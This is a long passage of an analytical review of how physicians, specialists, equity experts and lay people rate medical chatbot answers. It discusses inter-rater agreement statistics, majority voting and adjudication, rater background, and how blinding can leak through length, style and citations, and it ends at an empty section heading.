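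Part of that difference comes from how the HealthBench analysis defined a physician's effect. The 2.4% covers only general leniency, so it would miss a rater like C, who was strict on some criteria and lenient on others. When Borgohain and Mariathas also let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion was attributed to these individual differences instead. This implies that physicians' strictness on particular criteria accounted for roughly 8% of the total variation, more than three times the share from general leniency. Individual standards therefore mattered on HealthBench too, though much less than in C's scores for boundaries.

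The rating scale probably explains some of the remaining disagreement, since the raters in Mallinar and colleagues' study agreed more closely on yes/no items than on graded scales. Several studies in the review *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* reported that raters interpreted the same criterion differently or had trouble telling adjacent grades apart.

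*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much defined items might help raters agree. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The form had 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts, and these items determined the ratings on five aspects of safety. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.77, so experts don't inevitably disagree about how well a chatbot responds to suicide risk.

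This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric. The six clinicians all worked for the same company, Spring Health, and received feedback between batches. They also read whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists saw single replies. The alpha covers all five aspects of safety together, which can raise it. If chatbots nearly always do well on one aspect and often do badly on another, raters who know only this pattern will seem to agree.

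Even with this form, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" (63 of 229 disagreements). The scoring rule makes such large differences likely because a single harmful item is enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who disagree about one item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Explicit instructions don't guarantee agreement. In *Intelligence without intuition*, physiotherapists rated how models reasoned about low-back pain, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.12 even for the average of five raters. It was 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, the criterion with the most explicit instructions. The paper suggests that physiotherapists lack a consensus on how to manage low-back pain. If so, a rubric can't create that consensus. Agreement can also vary widely between tasks in the same project. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate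 Medical AI* (2026), it ranged from 67% on a set of landmark diagnostic cases to 95% on a set of management cases.

A small panel makes the ICC depend more on who is in it, although it doesn't lower the ICC on average. On boundaries, A and B had average ratings 0.28 points apart, while C's average was 1.41 points below B's. With another psychiatrist in C's place, agreement might have been much better, or there might have been a different outlier. The narrow confidence interval around the pooled ICC (0.245 to 0.293) doesn't rule out either possibility, because rating many answers doesn't make up for having only three raters.

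### Similar answers and small gaps

Some of the psychiatrists' ICCs may also be low because of range restriction, as many of the answers were similar in quality. Bove, Conti and Marella (2019), in *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement*, discuss an index that avoids this problem by measuring the spread of the scores for each answer separately. It is called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the raters' scores for an answer) / (variance expected if raters scored at random)

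If random raters used all five points of a scale equally often, the expected variance would be 2. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.33, so r_WG is 0.83. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a variance of 1, so r_WG is 0.5. Researchers usually consider values above 0.7 high agreement. Bove and colleagues prefer their own index, which is designed for ordered grades and doesn't require assumptions about random raters.

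Jafari and colleagues don't report r_WG, but they do report the average deviation of the three scores from their mean. This is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. For severity of harm, it averaged about 0.48, so the psychiatrists' scores were typically not much further apart than 4, 4 and 5. The low ICC on this criterion (0.186) is therefore probably due in large part to scores bunching near the top of the scale. For boundaries, the average deviation was about 0.77, a wider spread than 3, 4 and 5, so the psychiatrists did disagree on that criterion.

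Similar scores don't prove good judgement, however. The psychiatrists' agreement on severity shows that they saw little harm in most of the answers, but they might not all have recognised a dangerous one.

Results from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) also fit the idea that experts agree less when answers are similar in quality. Clinicians wrote their own rubrics for each case, and the researchers used these to rank ten outputs of a clinical AI system. In the baseline experiment, the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics had a median Kendall's tau of 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs of outputs in the same order. In three later experiments, where the scores were closer together, tau fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, or about 70% of pairs.

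Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on ADHD, but the difference is small. The average deviation was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. It was highest, at 0.602, for hallucinations. The gap of 0.137 points between suicidal thoughts and ADHD has a confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256, so it is probably not due to chance alone, though choosing topics near the two extremes makes a gap look larger. For both topics, the typical disagreement was greater than in a set of scores of 4, 4 and 5, and smaller than in a set of 3, 4 and 5.

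These figures also average over all eight criteria, so the psychiatrists' extra disagreement about the answers on suicide could have been about empathy or disclaimers rather than whether the answers were dangerous.

### What to do with disagreement

Suppose three clinicians score an answer +1, +1 and −2 for harmlessness on the MOOVE scale. Researchers can average the scores, use the majority score, ask the clinicians or another expert to resolve the disagreement, or publish all three scores.

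Averaging the raters' scores gives this answer a 0. The main advantage of averaging is that individual errors partly cancel out, which is why Sibony and Sunstein recommend combining independent judgements. But it can't remove an error that the raters share, such as all three overlooking the warfarin.

Jafari and colleagues object that an average may represent nobody's opinion. If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, for which the anchor describes a partial disclaimer in a slightly too directive answer, although neither psychiatrist thought that. The objection is strong if developers use the average to train a model or decide what is acceptable. It is weaker if a study only compares several models' average ratings from the same psychiatrists, because the comparison doesn't require an average to match anyone's view. Even then, the choice of raters affects the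 result. The three psychiatrists' average for boundaries was 3.16, and it would have been 3.73 if a second rater like A had replaced C.

A **majority vote** passes the answer, since two of the three scores are positive. It gives a clear verdict that one eccentric rater can't change. Bentley and colleagues used this method to set a reference rating for each conversation. The clinicians were unanimous on 74.7% of the ratings and split two to one on 25.1%. With two raters, as in most HealthBench cases, there is no majority when they disagree.

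An outvoted clinician may be the only one who noticed a rare danger. Suppose each clinician has a 60% chance of spotting a dangerous answer, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and errs independently of the others. If two of three clinicians must flag an answer, the panel catches 65% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the safe ones. If one flag is enough, the panel catches 94% but also flags 14% of the safe ones. A single flag is therefore a good reason to review an answer again, but when dangerous answers are rare, counting every flagged answer as a failure would overstate the failure rate.

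In adjudication, raters who disagree discuss the answer, or another expert decides. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists, who had already had a calibration session. They argue that more discussion might produce conformity, that adjudication would require someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that it assumes a correct answer exists. These arguments are convincing when raters disagree about how much a disclaimer should count, but they don't apply to whether an answer contains one or whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin.

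Evidence from pathology suggests that discussion resolves only some disagreements. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast pathologists judged ten difficult cases. After two consensus meetings, nine to eleven of them judged the cases again. The group was unanimous on two cases before the meetings and four afterwards. It remained divided on the other six, and the majority opinion reversed on two of those. In one case, a vote of 10 to 3 that atypia was present became 6 to 3 that it was absent. A consensus label for such a case could depend on when the group voted and who attended.

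Adjudicating only the largest disagreements saves time, but the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to how dangerous an answer is. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 answers on a scale from 0 to 24, and their scores differed on 125. The researchers averaged the two scores except for 18 answers with gaps of three to eight points, where they used a third expert's score. This works for a total score, but two experts could differ by two points because only one noticed a harmful recommendation, and the third expert would never see the answer. For safety-critical criteria, it would be better to adjudicate every disagreement about whether an answer fails.

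Reporting the spread means publishing every rater's score. Readers can then see if one clinician considered an answer dangerous, and check whether a conclusion depends on who did the rating. For example, the three raters in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* had only moderate agreement, but when each rater's scores in the English sample were analysed separately, the three models came out in the same order for empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation.

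A hospital that knows the spread of ratings still has to decide whether to use a model, and a developer who trains a model on ratings usually needs one label per answer. With two or three raters, the spread is also a poor estimate of how opinion would divide among clinicians in general.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters state their clinical outlook before they begin, so that studies can report scores by outlook. They also suggest that the weight given to each outlook could depend on the model's intended use, for example in a tool for a crisis hotline. A study would need several raters for each outlook, because with only one, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the outlook from that rater's personal habits.

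## Does it matter which experts, or patients, do the rating?

A study that compares raters by specialty, seniority, country or profession needs several raters in each group. Many published comparisons have only a handful of raters, so one person's habits can easily look like a group effect.

Expertise should matter most when a judgement depends on something the answer doesn't mention. In the warfarin case, nothing in answer A would make a lay reader doubt the ibuprofen, but a doctor would probably know that it interacts with warfarin. A pharmacist would probably notice a wrong dose. Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the answer may be true. There is less reason to expect experts to agree with one another or to be less swayed by a confident tone.

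### Specialists and generalists

*Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 study, includes a small comparison of specialists and generalists. It used 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford. For each question, the model (from March 2023 and able to search the web for this task), a generalist and a specialist in the relevant field wrote answers. Another specialist in that field and eleven other generalists then ranked the three answers by usefulness without knowing who had written them.

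The specialist raters preferred the model's answers to the generalists' answers 65% of the time, while the generalist raters preferred each about equally often. Both groups of raters preferred the specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that highly specialised raters may be needed to tell models from people as models approach human performance.

Twenty questions are too few to show that the specialists were less evenly split than the generalists. With one specialist rating each question, 65% is 13 of 20 votes, and the 95% interval, about 43% to 82%, includes an even split.

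Raters also said whether each answer contained anything "so incorrect as to cause patient harm". The specialists found no such error in 17 of the model's 20 answers and 19 of the generalists'. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the specialists preferred the model's answers because they were safer. Four of the model's answers, three of the generalists' and five of the specialists' drew objections from at least three of the eleven generalist raters. Some of the specialists' advice may have been correct but unfamiliar to the generalists. The study can't show whether this happened, because it had no independent check on which answers were harmful.

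Specialists sometimes give higher ratings than other clinicians. In *When AI speaks like a specialist* (2025), experts in inflammatory bowel disease gave answers from ChatGPT and from people an average of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.95 from other clinicians. The experts' average for accuracy was also higher, at 4.44 against 3.96. A specialist who recognises an answer as correct can give it full marks, whereas a clinician who can't check it may score it lower. The HealthBench data only weakly test whether matching raters to questions by specialty helps, so the case for matching rests mainly on the knowledge a question requires.

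### Junior and senior doctors

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) had evaluators at three levels of experience compare a chatbot's answers to questions about drug treatment with physicians' answers.

| Evaluator | Found errors in chatbot's answers | Found errors in physicians' answers | Preferred physicians' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% | 98.6% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% | 97.1% |
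| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% | 100% |

The three evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94) but much less on which answers contained errors (0.49). The researchers could have used any one of them to find the winner, but the chatbot's error rate would have been 33% or 56% depending on whom they asked.

The expert reported the most errors in both sets of answers, which could reflect better knowledge or a stricter idea of what counts as an error. The advanced evaluator found fewer errors than the beginner in the chatbot's answers, so the number didn't consistently rise with experience. Each answer also received only one judgement at each level, so the differences between levels could come from experience or from the habits of individual evaluators.

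Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, found that seniority appeared to affect preference. Ten board-certified psychiatrists compared mid-2025 answers from ChatGPT and the researchers' own model, MIND, to 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. Psychiatrists with less than five years' experience since certification chose ChatGPT 71.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for those with five to nine years and 46.1% for those with ten or more.

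These groups had four, four and two members. A single psychiatrist who always chose ChatGPT could raise the average of a group of four from 62% to 72%. Hish and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few raters to determine the effect of experience. The result also doesn't suggest that junior doctors are more easily impressed by length, because ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 45 words against MIND's 84. The psychiatrists as a whole rated MIND's answers complete more often than ChatGPT's (70.3% against 56.3%).

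In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models* (2026), junior and senior radiology residents gave similar ratings overall. Juniors rated ChatGPT-o1 significantly higher than seniors did, particularly for structure, but the two groups' ratings of DeepSeek-R1 did not differ significantly. The paper suggests this is because seniors know more of the common diagnostic pitfalls. That is plausible, but one or two significant differences could also arise by chance when two models are compared on nine criteria.

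### Physicians in different regions

Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, surveyed 52 physicians between March and May 2025. Each ranked three anonymous answers to each of three patient questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. One answer came from GPT-4.0, one from Meta AI and one from a physician whose credentials the forum's moderators had checked. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.63 for GPT-4.0, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the physician-written answers. GPT-4.0's answers ranked above the physician-written ones in 78% of 150 comparisons and above Meta AI's in 57%.

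The differences between regions were small compared with the overall preference for the models. GPT-4.0's average rank was 1.55 among the 25 physicians in North America, 1.59 among the 13 in Africa and 1.91 among the eight in Asia. By a rough calculation, the gap between Asia and North America has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.7 if every ranking is treated as independent, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because each physician supplied three rankings. Years in practice also made little visible difference. Physicians with less than five years gave GPT-4.0 an average rank of 1.58, and those with 10 to 15 years gave it 1.56.

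Europe and the "Americas" category had one respondent each, so the finding that Meta AI slightly led in those regions is based on two people. The abstract and the results section also give different averages for these respondents. The abstract gives 1.75 for the Americas, which can't be right if the respondent ranked three sets of answers, because three whole numbers can't average 1.75.

Brooks and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the subgroups and call the differences between them descriptive. The survey is reasonable evidence that these 52 physicians preferred the models' answers to Reddit replies. It can't show whether physicians in different regions have the same standards, because it could easily have missed a regional difference large enough to matter.

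### Physicians, equity experts and the public

A study of bias found the clearest differences between professional groups. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, asked 11 physicians, nine health-equity experts and 262 members of the US public to judge answers from Med-PaLM 2 for bias. An answer could be biased if, for example, it ignored some of the people a condition affects or accepted a prejudiced premise in the question. The equity experts' fields included social work, epidemiology and public health, though five also had medical training.

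| Questions | Physicians reported bias | Equity experts reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| 240 mixed questions, some meant to provoke bias | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Seven datasets designed to provoke bias | 14.1% | 12.6% |

The physicians and equity experts reported similar rates of bias on the second set, so the equity experts weren't simply stricter. On another set, of ordinary consumer questions, the physicians reported more bias than the equity experts. Members of the public, who rated only the mixed set, reported more bias than either group. Among them, younger people reported more than older people, and Black participants more than white participants.

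The choice of group also affected comparisons between models. When raters compared Med-PaLM 2 with the original Med-PaLM on ordinary questions, physicians saw no difference in bias in 96% of pairs, so a study with only physicians would have found almost no improvement. Equity experts saw no difference in 79% of pairs. They judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased in 19.3% and the original less biased in 2.0%.

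These figures don't show which group was right, because a group can report bias more often if it is more sensitive to bias or defines it more broadly. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that members of the public may have reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the knowledge to judge an answer. The form asked only about bias, so some raters may also have used it to record other faults.

Nine questions about false beliefs on race and medicine were closer to a test with known answers. Five physicians and five equity experts rated the model's answer to each. One answer repeated the false belief that skin thickness differs between Black and white patients, and only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Most raters also didn't flag answers that recommended kidney-function formulas that adjust for race, although newer recommended formulas leave race out. So relevant expertise didn't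 ensure that raters noticed well-documented errors.

### Patients and lay readers

Specialists and people playing patients seem to agree closely in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). The study tested AMIE, a Google system based on the 2023 model PaLM 2, in 159 simulated consultations by text chat. Each simulated patient consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE significantly better than the physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, and the patient-actors did so on 25 of 26.

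But the patient-actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, and they had no real illness to worry about. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of what patients without medical training would think. Many of the criteria concerned communication, and AMIE's longer, more structured messages may have impressed both groups.

The specialists found no significant difference in whether the advice on escalating care was appropriate or whether the consultation was free of made-up information. The actors' form didn't cover either question. Three specialists, matched to the case by specialty and region, rated each consultation with the correct diagnosis and notes on suitable tests and treatments in front of them. Having this information should make their ratings of the medical content more dependable, but the study doesn't show what specialists would notice without it.

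In the first Med-PaLM study, by Singhal and colleagues, five people in India with no medical background found 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 80.3% of Med-PaLM's and 91.1% of the clinicians'. They also thought 90.8% of Flan-PaLM's answers addressed the question's intent, although clinicians judged almost a third potentially harmful, since an answer can address a question directly and still be dangerous. The lay raters were asked only two questions, neither about harm, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed potential harm.

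Lay ratings may also distinguish poorly between models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same answers. The laypeople rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, and they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. Because the panels were small, these relationships may not hold for other models.

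Patients know whether they understand an answer, but doctors can only guess. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physician-written answers 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave them 2.10 for comprehension and 2.50 for trust. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the groups scored different qualities. The experts' scores also had no variation, perhaps because the experts treated the physicians' answers as the standard.

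Salmi and colleagues had a neuro-oncologist and one of her patients use the same rating form. The two gave similar scores for accuracy, but the patient gave lower scores for clarity and empathy, and their agreement on empathy was no better than chance (AC1 of 0.00). With only one person in each role, the difference could come from the individuals rather than their roles, but it is a good reason to ask patients directly about clarity and tone.

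### What lay readers notice in emotional support

Lay readers' limits are harder to define when the possible harm isn't a medical error. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit users who were upset or wanted advice. It distinguished *soothing*, which comforts the user, from *reframing*, which offers another way to see the situation, and *endorsement*, which mainly means agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame. For example, a reply endorses the user's interpretation if it agrees that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite.

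Two clinically trained raters and 94 US adults recruited online checked the replies for these behaviours. About three lay people rated each reply, and the researchers compared their majority vote with the experts' judgement in cases where both experts agreed.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay majority noticed it when present | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay majority reported it when absent | 41% | 20% | 14% |
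| Difference, in percentage points | 45 | 47 | 46 |
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of lay average with expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Chi and colleagues emphasise that lay raters missed 40% of the endorsement. But the false alarms suggest that the raters could distinguish each of the three behaviours from its absence about equally well, and were just more reluctant to report endorsement. Clearer instructions or examples might help them find more of it. The 60% they did catch also comes from only 30 instances, with an interval from 42% to 75%, so the data don't show that endorsement is harder to notice than reframing.

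The experts also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their kappa of 0.40 is about the same as the agreement between the lay and expert averages, although averaging inflates that second figure. Individual lay raters were much less reliable, with an ICC of 0.08 for endorsement, compared with 0.29 for soothing. A group's opinion on endorsement is therefore somewhat informative, but one person's is nearly useless.

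When Chi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to reply as a close friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than when they told it to reply as a therapist. Lay raters gave the two versions almost the same score for overall helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Helpfulness scores can therefore barely change when a model's behaviour does, though the raters weren't necessarily wrong, because endorsement is sometimes appropriate. The study didn't measure how endorsement affected users, and its raters were reading replies to other people's problems. Someone who is upset might find it harder to notice that a reply simply agrees with them.

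The limits of patients' ratings are clearer for medical facts, since lay readers often trust inaccurate advice. The evidence supports asking patients whether an answer is clear, respectful and usable, and people with the relevant knowledge whether it is correct and complete.

### Recruitment, time and fatigue

Differences between groups can also come from how researchers recruited them. The invitation from Brooks and colleagues said that their survey compared physicians with AI, and recipients could forward it to other doctors. People interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. More than half of the respondents had under five years in practice. The survey collected no identifying information, so the researchers could not check afterwards that every respondent was licensed. MedArena does check this for its US users. Surgeons and anaesthesiologists made up 44% of the sample, but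 the questions came from a general health forum, so some of them were probably judging answers outside their own field.

Payment and workload also vary. The physicians in the regional survey were unpaid volunteers, while Hish and colleagues gave each psychiatrist a $50 gift card for rating 38 pairs. Pfohl and colleagues paid all their raters. Each member of the public rated three answers, while the physicians rated a median of 344 items and one rated 3,006. At the physicians' median pace of 1.09 minutes per item, rating 3,006 items would take about 55 hours.

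Members of the public took a median of 13.1 minutes to rate their three answers, about four minutes each. They probably spent some of that time learning the task, but they may also have read more closely, which could partly explain why they reported more bias. The fastest rating by a physician took three seconds, too little time to read a long answer. A median of about a minute may be enough to spot a dangerous drug but leaves little time to work out what an answer should have included.

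Pfohl and colleagues list fatigue as one possible reason raters missed known errors, but they didn't test this. A study could test it by randomizing the order of answers for each rater, planting a few known errors, and checking whether raters catch fewer of them late in a session. Salmi and colleagues tried to prevent fatigue by encouraging their two raters to review at most three series of answers at a time.

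## What does blinding hide, and what does it leave visible?

The physicians in the regional survey by Brooks and colleagues knew from the invitation that they would be comparing doctors with AI, but they weren't told who wrote each answer. Many studies don't report whether they took even this precaution. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) reviewed 142 studies and counted 41 (29%) that reported blinding their raters, 20 (14%) that didn't blind them, and 80 (56%) that gave no information.

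Blinding stops raters from judging an answer more or less favourably because of the name attached to it, but they can still recognise the author by style or favour an answer because it is long.

### The procedure

A carefully blinded study takes several steps, each aimed at a different bias.

| Step | Bias it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names and logos | Expectations about a model or a profession | Recognisable style |
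| Randomise which answer is on the left | A habit of favouring one side | Some random error |
| Randomise the order of questions | Fatigue, and contrast with the previous answer | Fatigue itself, now spread evenly |
| Show all answers in one layout | Recognition by formatting, and the appeal of formatting | Wording, length and content |
| Hide the names from the analyst | Choices of analysis that favour one model | Choices made before the data came in |
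| Ask raters to guess the source | None, but it can reveal a leak | Doubt about what a correct guess means |

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took all of these steps except the last. They had 149 US physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. For each question, a computer drew two of the four systems and assigned them to sides at random. A custom display gave both answers the same layout, and nobody told the physicians which systems were in the study. The statistician also worked with coded names.

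The side on which an answer appears matters most when a rater can't decide. Suppose a clinician has no preference in 40 of 100 pairs and picks the left answer in 24 of them. A model that always appears on the left then gets eight more of these votes than the other model. If each model appears on the left half the time, the advantage evens out, but votes cast by habit still pull every win rate towards 50%. Researchers can check for the habit by counting how often the left answer wins across all pairs.

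Harmonising the format is harder because it can change the answers. Feng and colleagues standardised the display but left each system's answer at its own length. Other researchers also match length and language, which hides more but makes the editor partly responsible for the result. To make the two warfarin answers equally long, an editor would have to cut A or pad B, which might remove a useful detail or add one.

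Raters should guess the source only after scoring, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for clues. If they choose between two sources and are right in 60 of 100 cases, that is only weak evidence that the answers reveal their source, because chance alone could explain it. A clearer result can still mislead if raters can't recognise any style but believe that doctors give better advice than chatbots. If they prefer the doctor's answer in 70% of pairs and always guess that the answer they prefer is the doctor's, they will be right 70% of the time. Asking for their reasons can help distinguish guesses based on style ("it ended with a bulleted summary") from guesses based on quality ("it got the dose right").

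### What a label does to a rating

Researchers measure the effect of a label by showing people the same text under different labels. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports two experiments, with a total of 2,280 participants, that attributed identical medical advice to an AI, a physician, or a physician working with AI. Participants were biased against advice they thought involved AI, even with a physician supervising it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found a similar bias with a nurse in place of the physician. People considered advice more credible, and more worth following, when they thought it came from the nurse.

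Clinicians may react differently. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Physicians can judge such advice on its content, so they may rely less on the label than patients do. But equal averages don't show that every physician ignored the label. The average would also have stayed the same if half of them had added half a point for AI and the other half had subtracted half a point.

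Clinicians do seem to care about AI use when they judge a colleague. Medical Economics (2025) reports an experiment in which 276 clinicians rated a physician's clinical skill and overall competence lower if the physician appeared to rely on generative AI for a treatment decision. Ratings still fell, but by less, when the physician used AI only to verify the decision. This is compatible with the October study, because a clinician can think less of a doctor who asks a chatbot and still accept the chatbot's advice.

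Experiments with financial advice come closest to separating the effect of the label from that of the text. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a design in which some participants see advice with its correct label (AI, expert or online community), some with no label and some with a false one. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the overall quality of the same AI advice 0.47 standard deviations higher with an expert's label than with no label. Advice written in an expert's style outscored the AI advice by 0.27 to 0.60 standard deviations on most criteria, so the false label's effect on overall quality was about as large as a typical difference between the texts. However, the label had a clear effect on only a few criteria, and relabelling the expert advice made little difference to its ratings.

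Knowing that a model wrote the advice can bias raters in a direction that is hard to predict, so a study without blinding can't simply correct for it. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* (2026), 67 doctors and therapists knew that they were rating ChatGPT. The paper acknowledges that novelty could have raised their scores or scepticism could have lowered them, and it treats the results as clinicians' perceptions of the advice.

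### Blinded and unblinded ratings in one hospital

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five physicians at an Israeli hospital to rate answers both with and without knowing the source. In the first stage, each physician put five difficult cases from practice to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, and rated the final answers. In the second, each submitted five new cases and received four reports on each, three from the same models and one from a researcher who had searched the literature by hand. The median satisfaction score for the models' answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

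It would be easy to read this as evidence that labels don't matter, but the stages differed in much more than blinding:

- The cases were different.
- In the first stage, the physicians ran the conversations themselves, could ask up to ten questions per case in each model, and decided when to stop. In the second, researchers did the asking.
- The first-stage answers appeared as the models had written them, while the researchers gave the second-stage reports a similar layout, length and language style.
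- The blinded answers contained 1,091 citations, compared with 253 in the unblinded ones.

Any of these differences could have hidden an effect of the label. For example, physicians may have marked the models down because they knew the source, but up because they could ask follow-up questions. The study was also small and, by the paper's calculation, could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more if scores had a standard deviation of one point. A cleaner test would give the physicians one set of answers and reveal the source of a random half of those answers.

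The second stage on its own is a proper blinded comparison, although the physicians knew that one of the four reports came from a person. They rated the human reports significantly higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not overall (p = 0.10). None of the three differences would remain significant after a standard multiple-testing correction for the nine comparisons.

The study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues also can't show whether blinded physicians judge more accurately. The hospital's ethics board didn't allow the answers to guide care, and the researchers collected no data on accuracy or safety.

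### How the source leaks

Models answer in characteristic styles. One may open with a one-line verdict, another with a heading, and a third may end by offering to write a letter. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), nine physicians graded five systems without blinding, because the structure of the answers made each system easy to identify.

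Most researchers hide the names anyway and mention the problem as a limitation. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, Isleyen and Aydemir (2026) used a random order, concealed the models' names and told raters not to try to identify the platform. Such an instruction can't stop raters from recognising a familiar layout, and readers can't tell from it how often that happened. Isleyen and Aydemir were themselves the two raters, and they had also written the questions.

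Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, concede that some of their 11 models may have had recognisable styles, but suggest that the number of answers (6,600) made it hard for raters to identify individual models. It is at least as likely that the number made identification easier, because the two raters saw about 600 answers from each model and so had many chances to learn its style.

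Citations can also reveal which system wrote an answer, because each system has its own citation style and favours certain sources. Feng and colleagues therefore hid the citations in their main analysis and showed them only to a separate group of about a third of the physicians.

A disclaimer such as "I am an AI and cannot examine you" identifies the author as a model, so a researcher who compares models with doctors has good reason to delete it. But one of the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave high marks for boundaries only to answers with such a disclaimer. Deleting it would protect the blinding but also remove what this psychiatrist was scoring.

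A leak in blinding matters most when raters have a reason to favour one source. Feng and colleagues checked for this by comparing physicians who had an OpenEvidence account with those who didn't. OpenEvidence did better than its rivals in both groups, but by a smaller margin among physicians without an account. The account holders may have recognised the tool's style or grown used to it. They may also have signed up because they already liked that kind of answer.

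Length can affect a vote even if the rater doesn't know which system wrote the answer. In the same study, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and came last on all five criteria. Neither blinding nor style control can show how much of that gap is due to length itself and how much to content the shorter answers left out.

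### Doctors against models

Even when blinded, raters are most likely to guess who wrote an answer when they compare doctors with models, because people and models write so differently. Two models may both produce 300 words with headings, while a hurried doctor may write three sentences that include a typo.

The best-known example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*, which Ayers, Poliak and colleagues published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2023. They took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers, which were unlabeled and in random order, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They also found the chatbot's answers more empathetic, according to *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*.

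The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211, so after a few pairs a rater could probably have guessed the author from the length alone. Even a rater who never guessed was comparing a short reply, which a volunteer wrote in their spare time, with one four times as long. The study is good evidence that professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to Reddit replies in 2023, but much weaker evidence about what the same doctors would have written for their own patients, with access to their records and time to explain.

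Later studies with texts of similar length had mixed results. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), three physicians reviewed clinical notes without knowing who had written them. The median length was 118 words for the doctors' notes and 128 for the notes from each of two models. The raters still considered the notes from one model, LLaMA-Clinic, more ready to use than the doctors' notes, so a model can win without a large advantage in length. Ben Shitrit and colleagues also matched length, and found that the human reports did at least as well as the models'. The two studies differed too much in their tasks and human writers to show how length affects ratings.

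Lay readers may be easier to blind than doctors. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reports that participants couldn't tell doctors' answers from a model's but preferred the model's, so their preference can't have come from recognising the source. Clinicians who use chatbots every day may be much better at recognising a model's answers, which is a reason to ask them to guess the source.

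### Two blinded comparisons with opposite winners

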